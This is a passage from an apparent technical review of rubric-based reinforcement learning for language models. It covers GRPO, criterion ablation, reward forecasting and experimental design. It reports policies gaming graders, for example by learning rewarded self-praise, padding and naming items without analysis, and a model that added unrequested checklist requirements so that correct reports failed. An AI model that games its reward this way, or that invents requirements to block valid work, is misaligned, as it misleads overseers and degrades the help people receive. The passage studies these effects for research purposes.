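| HealthBench | Well-wishing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
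| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | None | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful answers (those with a rubric score above 0.5) and unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it was more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, the model adopted features with higher odds ratios sooner. This makes sense because training on the rubric already favours a feature that tends to appear in good answers. Self-praise initially appeared more often in poor answers, so their low rubric scores counteracted the bonus, much as they would for a suppressed criterion.

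The pattern is based on six runs, and the odds ratios are imprecise. When Wang and colleagues repeated the medical run on particular words with other bonus sizes, its odds ratio ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. That range is wider than the gap in the table between 0.86 and 0.91, two runs whose onsets are 210 steps apart. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is initially, which could affect the onset.

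The size of the bonus had a smaller effect than the choice of feature. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made the onset earlier, from step 133 to 70 for particular words on HealthBench and from step 316 to 262 for the fixed format on VerInstruct. The format also spread slowly. Its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. One likely reason is that the format was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format in 66% of trials and the other features in at least 95%.

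All six runs damaged the ability that the rubric was meant to train. Test scores were 6.0 to 9.6 points lower than with ordinary rubric training on VerInstruct, and 3.0 to 11.3 points lower on HealthBench. The three VerInstruct models scored below the untrained model's 31.7. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets, possibly because it was the feature least associated with good answers.

The damage sometimes extended to other tasks. On a general writing test, the untrained model scored 4.5. After VerInstruct training, the score was 4.4 without a bonus and between 3.9 and 4.0 with one. After HealthBench training, it was 4.1 without a bonus and 3.3 with the self-praise bonus. Results were mixed on Arena-Hard, a broader test with a language-model judge. The VerInstruct model that had learned self-praise beat the one trained without a bonus, by 10.5 to 8.5, perhaps because the judge also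 gave self-praise higher scores.

Features such as ending a medical answer with self-praise may cause these off-target effects directly. The bonus also changes GRPO's divisor, which can weaken the pressure to meet the rubric, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset from training logs, without access to the separate rewards or the name of the feature. Across the six runs, its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. It was less reliable at naming the cause. It described the well-wishing phrases as padding, and on HealthBench, where the rewarded phrase was "feel free", it listed the problem as excessive length. An experimenter who doesn't know what a grader rewards could misread an ablation's results in the same way.

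In the other two settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that it didn't discover the reward because well-wishing is too rare in answers to VerInstruct's instructions and the fixed format is too rare in medical answers. If so, the feature acted like an unexplored criterion. They could have tested this explanation by first training the policy on a few answers that contain the feature, but they did not test it.

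The model produced well-wishing phrases 98.7% of the time when asked, so inability does not explain the result for that preference. On HealthBench, the same preference took effect earlier than any other. A rewarded feature can therefore have no detectable effect in one dataset and change the policy quickly in another. The length of training also matters. If the experiment had ended at step 400, self-praise would have appeared to have no effect in either dataset.

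## Can the effect of a removal be predicted without retraining?

Measuring the effect of every criterion in a 30-criterion rubric by retraining takes 30 extra training runs, or 90 if the experimenter runs each one three times to measure the variation between runs. Methods that need less compute start from answers the experimenter already has. Some predict how the reward would change, and others predict how the policy would change. There seems to be no published study that tests such a prediction by removing a rubric criterion and retraining. The closest tests involve other changes to the reward.

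### Replaying logged verdicts

If the training log stores every verdict, the experimenter can recalculate the advantages as if one criterion had never counted. This takes no new answers and no grader calls. Let $A_i$ be the original advantage of rollout $i$ and $A_i^{(-k)}$ its advantage without criterion $k$. GRPO's advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the two sets is the average product:

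$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,A_i^{(-k)}$$

For the four answers about the feverish child, the correlation is 1.00 without the plain-language criterion (C), so removing C would leave the update unchanged. The correlation is 0.89 without home treatment (B) and 0.45 without emergency advice (A), so removing A would change the update most.

A correlation of 1 guarantees an identical update, but lower values are only a rough guide, because rollouts with similar text push the model's parameters in similar directions. The correlation is undefined for groups in which only the removed criterion gave the rollouts different scores. These groups stop contributing to training, so the experimenter should count them separately.

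Replay describes masking exactly. But if the experimenter deletes the criterion and the grader reads the whole rubric, the experimenter would have to regrade a sample of rollouts with the shorter rubric.

The bigger limitation is that replay predicts only the first updates, not the final model. A policy trained without the criterion would soon write different answers, and the log has no verdicts on those. Research on tracing the influence of training samples has the same problem. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) attributes behaviour within one round of training, while the rollouts are fixed. *RL-IF* (2026) calls this view myopic, because removing a sample also changes the rollouts that the policy produces later.

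### From advantages to behaviour

The correlation does not show which behaviours will change. To forecast that, the experimenter can measure a behaviour $f$ in each logged rollout, such as its length or whether it contains emergency advice, and compare it with the change in advantage. With $\Delta_k(B)$ again standing for the criterion's effect on the behaviour, the forecast is

$$\Delta_k(B) \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{Cov}_x\bigl(f,\;A-A^{(-k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

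The covariance is computed across rollouts for the same prompt $x$, then averaged over prompts. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

In the fever example, criterion A has a covariance of +0.45 with emergency advice and −0.28 with home treatment, so removing A should make emergency advice rarer and home-treatment advice more common. The forecast also covers behaviours that no criterion mentions, such as answer length. If emergency advice adds 40 words to an answer and home treatment adds 120, A's covariance with length is −15 words, so removing A should make the answers longer.

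Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this kind of forecast on reward models instead of rubrics. They produced eight altered reward models by retraining one to value four features more or less: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. A ninth, retrained in the same way but with the values unchanged, served as a control. They sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from six partly trained policies and calculated every forecast before starting the 54 training runs of 200 steps each.

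Two of the altered reward models made the answers grow out of control, and the team excluded them under a rule set in advance. The other six gave 24 forecasts of whether a feature would rise or fall. Of these, 20 had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 were correct. After the team fitted one constant per feature to the results, the forecasts also explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

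That first set of runs used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. With GRPO, on three of the starting policies, all 22 consistent forecasts were correct, and the forecasts explained 75% of the changes. In a stricter test, the team replaced the reward model with better ones and kept the constants from the earlier runs. All seven consistent directions were forecast correctly, and the forecasts explained 66% of the changes.

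These results are encouraging for replay because removing a criterion is also a known change to the reward. But a removal resembles the edits that lowered a feature's value, which were harder to predict. When the reward for headers fell, the policy at first changed as expected, but by step 200 it had changed two to three times as much as predicted. When the team recalculated the covariance after 400 steps in a later experiment, the incentive created by the cut had doubled in one setting and reversed in another.

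Predictions of quality became unreliable earlier in training than predictions of single features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also predicted how each edit would change the gap between the reward used in training and the scores of stronger judges. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a short trial run would have ranked the edits in nearly the reverse of their later order. The better reward models kept their order throughout. They recommend recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint, which for a rubric would mean replaying the verdicts on fresh rollouts.

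Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related forecast that the company used while training an open-weight model with GRPO. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, and $g$ the gap in average reward between rollouts with and without it, measured in within-group standard deviations. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour then change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

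where $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. In the fever example, half of the answers contain emergency advice, and $g$ is 1.79. Without criterion A it is 0, so the equation predicts that emergency advice will stay at 50%. For home treatment, $g$ rises from 0.89 to 2, so that advice should spread more than twice as fast at first.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and measured everything else from a few dozen groups of rollouts before training. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for rewards predicted how much each part of the reward would improve, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. These parts targeted different principles, such as accuracy, and were not lines of a single rubric. The company also reports that the equation predicted whether unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards.

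To make such a forecast, the equation needs both a behaviour's starting rate and its advantage under the reward. CHERRL's odds ratio similarly compared a feature's frequency in good and bad answers. Timing is harder to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of cheating on coding tasks did not determine when cheating took over, and that the timing varied between repeated runs.

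### Editing answers and watching the reward

An experimenter can also edit an answer and grade it again, rather than rely on differences between existing rollouts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 100, under the ordinary weighted sum, the same sum with the extra criterion on answering what was asked, and ProRubric.

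| Edit | Weighted sum | Sum with extra criterion | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes the reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, mentioning an item raises the reward a lot, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by almost nothing. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by dropping that advice and mentioning one more item.

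The two middle columns come from rubrics that differ by a single line, so comparing them gives an estimate of what removing that line would do. Without it, the reward for naming an item more than doubles and the penalty for a needless test disappears. The training result was in the direction this estimate implies, with appropriateness 8.2 points lower without the line. This is the nearest thing to a test of such a prediction for a single rubric criterion, but it covers only one, and the researchers did not turn the edits into a numerical forecast.

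Editing answers can also show how a grader interprets a criterion. Adding rubric terms to the untrained model's answers raised the share that failed the extra criterion from 54.0% to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore mostly discouraged padding, and a developer who removed it should expect longer answers rather than worse omissions.

Across seven versions of the medical reward, those that gave less credit for naming an item tended to produce more appropriate answers after training, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The versions that gave the most and least credit ranked last and first for appropriateness, but the order of the other five was mixed.

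Comparing domains gives a harder test. The researchers repeated the edits on 300 training prompts in each of four domains and added an edit that inserted correct, relevant but unrequested material. They then measured how training on the weighted sum changed appropriateness, using 200 prompts per domain and the same four general criteria in every domain.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Change in appropriateness after training |
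|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The edits correctly predict that medicine is the most vulnerable domain. Naming an item earns no reward in science, yet the trained model's answers became less appropriate there than in dialogue. The researchers attribute this to the reward for unrequested material. But that reward is higher in writing than in science, and writing improved. They suggest that in writing tasks, policies may work new material into the text rather than append it.

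Edits can mislead partly because they change a single feature, whereas a policy learns from whole answers in which features occur together. To compare edits with the covariance, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured each feature's value by deleting it from responses and leaving every other character in place, then used these values to forecast the same 200-step runs. The forecasts again got all 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the changes, compared with 82% for the covariance. Most of the gap came from length, where edits explained 7% of the changes and the covariance explained 84%. A reward model that gave more reward for headers also gave more to the longer answers that tended to contain them, and deleting a header does not capture that effect.

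Deleting one feature at a time also misses overlap between features. In the same study, deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter who suspects that two criteria reward the same behaviour should therefore also edit out both features together.

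### Sharing out a checklist's decision

Calculating Shapley values by training a policy on every subset of criteria usually takes too much computation. Asgari and colleagues instead calculate them for a grader's decisions, which takes almost no computation when an answer must pass every check. If $F$ is the set of checks an answer fails, each check in $F$ has a $1/|F|$ share in the decision to fail it, and every other check has 0.

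To see why, imagine adding the checks to an empty checklist in random order. The decision changes from pass to fail when the first check in $F$ arrives, and each check in $F$ is equally likely to be first. Their example has four checks and five reports:

| Report | True quality | Failed checks | Share of each failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 |
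| 4 | Correct | D | 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | – |

A's shares on flawed reports add up to a credit of 1.5, B's to 0.83, and C's and D's to 0.33 each. D also has a blame of 1 for failing a correct report. Only A catches report 1, so deleting A would let that flawed report through. Deleting B or C alone would change no decision. Deleting D would let the correct report pass, and B and C would still catch report 3.

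The team used these figures to control how language models revise checklists. When Claude Opus repeatedly reviewed a handwritten checklist for security reports, it added requirements that the task did not include, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check that caught at least one flawed report, and just 2 had helped fail a correct one.

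Asgari and colleagues therefore built a filter that blocks deleting any check with a unique catch and adding any check with blame. The filter alone did not protect a check for unexpected omissions, because each setting had only one labelled example of that flaw. When they also froze all checks that came from people or from labelled examples, 9 of 10 series of revisions stayed within 5 points of their starting quality.

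These shares explain the grader's decisions on a fixed set of reports. They do not predict what a policy would learn, and the team did not train one. Check B looks dispensable in the example because both reports that fail it also have other faults. A policy trained without B might learn to avoid those other faults but keep the one B catches, since no other check would penalise it. Recalculating the shares on that policy's reports would reveal failures that only B catches, but this requires the training that the method was supposed to replace.

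For a weighted sum, calculating Shapley values adds no information, because each criterion's share of an answer's reward is the points the answer earned on it, which anyone can read from the rubric.

### Tracing gradients and combining policies

Influence methods estimate how much a training example contributed to a behaviour by comparing gradients. An example gets credit if its update points in the direction that makes the behaviour more likely. Since an advantage is a sum over criteria, an experimenter could in principle split each update by criterion and estimate each criterion's contribution in the same way.

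A test on whole rollouts gives reason for caution about such predictions. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to train a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, by adding a bonus to some early rollouts. In a closely matched setup, retraining without the rollouts that got the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many random rollouts had no effect, so the true cause was known.

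The influence methods found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size did as well or better in two of three runs. The bonus had made rewards differ within groups, which GRPO needs in order to learn, so the methods had mostly detected which steps trained the model rather than which rollouts taught it the behaviour. When Nautiyal compared rollouts from the same group, the results changed from run to run, and in one case between two samples of answers from the same model.

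Another approach does require training, but fewer runs. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, train one policy $\pi_k$ on each reward and combine them to preview what training on a weighted sum would produce:

$$\pi_{\text{sum}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. Leaving out one factor gives a preview of removing that reward. For the seven guidelines for research plans, seven training runs would be enough to preview all 128 subsets and to estimate each guideline's Shapley value.

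The formula is exact only if every policy is the best possible under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the word-by-word version used to generate text is a further approximation. The method still worked well in experiments with small models. For three mixtures of correctness and length rewards on mathematics problems, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. With GRPO, the strength of the combination needed adjusting because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which discards their scale. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures missing from the sampled answers.

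## How should a criterion ablation be run so that its result can be trusted?

A forecast can narrow 30 criteria down to the few worth testing, but testing them still requires retraining the model. Suppose a developer's medical rubrics often contain the line "states when to seek emergency care", and the developer wants to know whether that line is why the trained model gives such advice. Whether the answer is reliable depends partly on choices made before the first training run.

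### Before training

The developer first has to choose what to remove. A single line is suitable if it recurs across many prompts and no other line covers the same thing. The developer can find most near-copies by searching the rubrics for similar wording, and others by checking the training log for lines whose verdicts agree across rollouts for the same prompt. If a line has near-copies, the developer should remove them along with it. If the question is about safety advice in general, the developer should remove the whole safety dimension, though that experiment cannot show which of its lines mattered.

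If the grader reads the whole rubric at once, the developer also has to choose between masking the criterion and deleting it. Masking is better for attributing effects to the criterion, while deletion is better if the developer plans to drop it from the rubric.

It is also worth checking beforehand that the grader's verdict depends on the behaviour. *MetaRubric* describes a test on 1,000 rollouts that had passed a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything in each answer that was needed to meet the criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini then still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed in the original answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. When the edit removed only general statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their passes, respectively, so the required content made surprisingly little difference. With a grader like this, removing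 the emergency-care criterion might mostly remove a reward for sounding cautious.

Finally, the developer should write down which behaviour they expect to change, the direction and rough size of the change, the training step for the comparison, and the measures that should stay the same. The covariance forecast from logged verdicts can supply the numbers. An ablation of a 30-criterion rubric produces at least 30 results, and at the 95% level one or two of them will appear to change by chance. Without a written prediction, the developer can easily find an explanation for these chance results.

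### What to measure, and at which point in training

A reference grader should score the answers of both policies on the removed criterion and on all the others. The developer should also track behaviours that no criterion rewards, such as answer length or the number of headings, because side effects often appear in them. The removed criterion needs its own set of test questions where it applies. If only a fifth of the questions call for emergency advice, a fall of 10 points on those questions becomes a fall of 2 points when averaged over the whole set.

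Test sets also have to be large enough. A rate near 50% has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points with 36 answers and 2.2 points with 500. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recalls a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

One way to reduce grading costs is to use expensive models only for evaluation. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 different graders, which judged up to three criteria per call, and evaluated the results with three stronger graders from different developers, which judged one criterion per call. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the evaluation graders, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, one of the training graders.

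Their results are also a reason to keep the same training grader in every run. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 as the grader and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the reference graders. Changing the grader along with the rubric could hide the effect of the removed criterion.

The reference grader also needs to be checked. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro against 29,511 physician verdicts. It agreed with individual physicians at a balanced F1 of 0.62, close to the average of 0.65 between physicians, but it fell furthest behind them on complex responses. A developer whose criterion concerns complex cases should have people label a sample to check the grader.

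The main comparison should evaluate both policies at the same training step, preferably averaging the results over several checkpoints. However, removing an influential criterion can make a policy learn faster or slower, so two policies at the same step may be at different stages of learning. A second comparison can match them on distance from the starting model $\pi_0$, measured as the average of $\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi_0(o \mid x)$ over each policy's own answers.

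Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for rubric dropout, matching policies on the share of criteria that the training grader passed but the reference grader rejected. When that share was 40% on the medical test, the reference grader gave 28.5% to the policy trained without dropout and 31.3% to the one trained with 50% dropout, so dropout did more than delay the same decline.

The developer can also control for answer length, either by comparing checkpoints with the same average length or by adjusting the scores for length. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score and finds that its ranking of methods stays the same. But if the emergency-care line makes answers longer because the advice takes up space, controlling for length removes some of the line's effect, so the results should include comparisons with and without the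 control.

### Control runs

A difference between a policy trained with the line and one trained without it has several possible causes. Four further comparisons can separate them.

The simplest way to estimate chance variation is to train on the full rubric again, changing only the seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). Plesner and colleagues ran some configurations more than once, but one repeat also changed the software that served the grader, so they do not use these runs for that estimate.

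Repeating an ablation with only new seeds may be too narrow a test. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three draws of training data with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in each of the three settings, and most of the variance came from the data draw and unexplained variation between runs. Repeated runs should therefore also use different samples of prompts, with the same set of samples used for every version of the rubric.

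In another control, the developer removes a randomly chosen criterion with similar influence on training. The two criteria should contribute similar amounts to the variance of the reward, $w^2p(1-p)$ averaged over prompts, or change the logged advantages by a similar amount when the developer replays the log without each one. Matching their written weights isn't enough. If removing the random criterion also reduces emergency advice, any removal of that size would probably do the same.

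Removing a saturated criterion tests the experiment itself, since the removal should have no effect at first. However, it is hard to find a criterion that is truly saturated. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write video scripts, using eight rollouts per prompt. When they kept only four of the eight, one of the other rollouts had lost marks in 13.2% of the cases where a criterion looked saturated. When they kept six, the figure was 4.7%.

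A saturated criterion can also become active again after it is removed. In RARE, a language model replaces criteria on which all eight scripts get full marks. At the end of the first pass through the data, Tian and colleagues sampled eight new scripts for each of 939 prompts with replaced criteria. All eight scripts still met every replaced criterion on only 56% of these prompts, although 87% of individual scripts did. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because it is partly luck when all eight scripts pass, and no run kept the old criteria for comparison. The developer should keep recording verdicts on the removed criterion, which masking makes easy.

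The last control separates the effect of losing a criterion from the effect of the extra weight that GRPO then usually gives the remaining criteria. The developer can train a version that masks the criterion but still divides by the standard deviation of the full rubric's rewards. In the example of the feverish child, the value of home-treatment advice would stay at 0.89 instead of rising to 2. This version's updates are smaller overall, so it may also learn more slowly. Such a run might have shown why Loye and colleagues' agents became safer without the argument-safety criteria.

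Three runs each for the full rubric, the ablation and these three altered versions add up to 15 runs. Plesner and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours for a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the whole experiment would take about 360 GPU-hours.

### How large a difference has to be

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a score across runs with the same rubric, and let $n$ be the number of runs for each version. Two versions differ at the 95% level if the gap between their averages exceeds

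$$t_{2n-2}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t_{2n-2}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the fact that the developer has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. With $\sigma = 2$ points and three runs each, the square root brings the standard error to 1.63 points and $t$ is 2.78, so the gap has to exceed about 4.5 points.

If the true effect were equal to the 4.5-point threshold, the measured gap would exceed it only about half of the time. The true effect would have to be about 6 points for an 80% chance of detection. For the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect, the developer would need 17 runs of each version.

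The value of 2 points fits the little evidence there is. Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with each form of dropout, and the gaps between repeated runs imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. But four runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10 points.

Some reported spreads are smaller. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a standard deviation of about 0.4 points over three seeds on medical questions like those used in training, and a wider spread on HealthBench. That method trains the model without a grader, so GRPO may vary more. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which rewards code that passes tests, reports 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 for models with 32 billion. A developer who trains a large model and tests it on questions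 like those used in training may therefore need only a smaller margin, but should measure the spread first.

Error bars from resampling the test questions do not measure the spread between training runs. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* gives standard errors of at most 0.8 points over 2,500 test questions and treats differences below about 1 point as noise, but it trains each configuration only once. If the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, were 2 points, two runs of an identical recipe would differ by more than 1 point nearly three-quarters of the time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe with different seeds and found that training variation was about twice the sampling variation that papers usually report.

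The sign of an effect can also change between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models on each of two rewards and measured how strongly a behaviour depended on a given input. With the reward for accuracy, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own. An experimenter who trained only one model could therefore have concluded that the effect was positive or that it was negative, depending on the run.

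Adding runs helps most when there are only a few. On the simulated control tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the average confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and later seeds added less. But a small number of runs can miss an unusual pattern. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the scores fell into two separate clusters, which became apparent only with the tenth seed.

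Pairing runs that share a seed and a data sample can reduce noise, but three pairs give only three differences for estimating the spread, so $t$ rises from 2.78 to 4.30. At $\sigma = 2$, pairing lowers the threshold only if the scores within pairs have a correlation above about 0.6. The correlation could be that high if the data sample causes most of the variation, as in the agent experiments.

### Testing 20 criteria at once

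A leave-one-out ablation of 20 recurring criteria needs 21 versions of the rubric, or 63 runs at three each. Pooling the spread across all 21 versions gives a better estimate of $\sigma$ and lowers the threshold from 4.5 to 3.3 points. But if no criterion has an effect, 20 comparisons at the 95% level still produce one false alarm on average. A strict correction for this raises the threshold to about 5.3 points.

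Additional runs help most when they use the full rubric, because all 20 comparisons share those runs. Increasing the number of full-rubric runs from 3 to 12 reduces the standard error of each comparison from 1.63 to 1.29.

A screening design gets more information from each run by removing many criteria at once. In the 24-run design that the statisticians Plackett and Burman published in 1946, each run uses about half of the criteria, and each criterion is present in 12 runs and absent from 12. Among the 12 runs that include a given criterion, every other criterion is present in exactly 6. The effect of a criterion is the average score of the 12 runs with it minus the average of the 12 without it, so with 20 criteria, every run contributes to all 20 estimates.

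| Design | Runs | Standard error of each effect | GPU-hours at 24 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, three runs per version | 63 | 1.63 | 1,512 |
| Leave-one-out, 12 full-rubric runs | 72 | 1.29 | 1,728 |
| Plackett–Burman | 24 | 0.82 | 576 |
| Plackett–Burman with mirror image | 48 | 0.58 | 1,152 |

If the developer knows $\sigma$ from earlier runs, the 24-run design can detect effects above 1.6 points. Otherwise, the developer has only the design's three unused columns for estimating noise, and the threshold rises to 2.6 points.

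The screening design works well when criteria act independently, but the effect of an overlapping criterion depends on which others are present. In the earlier example of a duplicated criterion, adding either copy raises the rate of emergency advice by 28 points if the other is absent and by 2 points if it is present. The design averages these effects, giving 15 points for each copy, the same as the Shapley value.

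The interaction also distorts the estimates for unrelated criteria. Half of the difference between 2 and 28 is −13 points, and the design shifts the estimates in 9 of its 21 other columns up or down by a third of this, about 4.3 points. That is more than five times the standard error, so a plain-language criterion with no influence on emergency advice could appear to have a large effect. Adding the mirror image of the design, which swaps present and absent criteria in every run, cancels this distortion. The total is then 48 runs, still fewer than leave-one-out requires.

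Even then, the estimates apply to a rubric about half the size of the original. In GRPO, halving a rubric of equally influential, independent criteria increases the influence of each remaining criterion by about 40%. It makes sense to group near-duplicate criteria first, then screen the groups, and then run a full ablation with controls on the two or three groups that stand out.

### When the criterion applies

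A criterion's effect may depend on when in training it is applied. A branched experiment can test this by removing the criterion partway through training instead of from the start. The developer trains one policy on the full rubric up to some step, copies it, and continues training one copy with the full rubric and the other without the criterion.

Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of one revision to a shared six-criterion rubric. For each of three types of video, they took the checkpoint from just before the first revision, between steps 16 and 22, and trained two copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. Both copies started with the same optimizer state, random state and data order. On average, the copy trained with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20.

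Starting both branches from the same point removes the variation that builds up before they split, but not the variation that comes later, because the two policies soon write different scripts and their random choices no longer match. One pair of branches per type of video gives no estimate of how far two branches drift apart by chance. A third branch with the old rubric and a new random state would provide one. The gap between the branches was also still growing at step 20. In full training runs, averaged over four seeds, revising the shared rubric five times gained 1.08 points.

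*MetaRubric* revises its criteria and weights throughout training, so it also tested whether the final rubric would work as well if used from the beginning. It tested this on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions and on questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
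| Rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Retraining with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the method's gains, less than ordinary GRPO did. Keeping the initial wording and weights throughout recovered about 9.9% and 22.0%, so starting with the final rubric was no better than starting with the initial one. This comparison is fair only if both runs kept the rest of the method, such as its checks for evidence.

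One explanation is that late revisions address the mistakes of a policy that has already learned the basics. An untrained policy may not yet have explored such criteria. The experiment does not establish this, because it has only one run per configuration. With a spread of 2 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 5.5 points to rule out chance, and the largest gap is 4.6, although the gaps in both tests are in the same direction.

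*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) varies the timing more directly. It sorts HealthBench criteria into five categories, such as accuracy and completeness, and rewards only one category at each stage of training. Training on the same categories in three orders led to different scores. The size of the noise is unclear, because the paper gives its largest standard error as 0.18 points in one sentence and 1.67 in the next.

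Two ablations of the emergency-care line would therefore be more informative than one. If the model rarely gives emergency advice when the line is missing from the start of training, but keeps giving it when the developer removes the line halfway through, then the model needed the criterion to learn the habit but not to keep it.

### Diagnosing unclear results

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
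| The behaviour does not change | Another criterion rewards it too | Remove the whole cluster of similar criteria |
| The behaviour does not change, and the criterion's verdicts never varied | The criterion was saturated or unexplored | Look up its pass rates in the log, then test it from a checkpoint where they vary |
| The behaviour survives masking but fades after deletion | The grader's other verdicts respond to the criterion's text | Grade the same answers with each criterion in a separate call |
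| Many other behaviours become stronger together | The remaining criteria count for more | Repeat the removal with the full rubric's standard deviation |
| The training grader's verdicts change and the reference grader's do not | The policy had learned something that only the training grader accepts | Delete the required content from passing answers and grade them again |
| The effect appears at one checkpoint and not at another | The policies learn or decline at different speeds | Average over checkpoints and match distance from the starting model |
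| Removing a random criterion has the same effect | Any removal of that size changes training in this way | Repeat with other random criteria |
| Removing a saturated criterion has an effect | Chance, or the criterion has become active again | Add runs and follow its verdicts after removal |
| The effect changes sign between runs | Variation between runs is larger than the effect | Add runs with new seeds and new samples of prompts |
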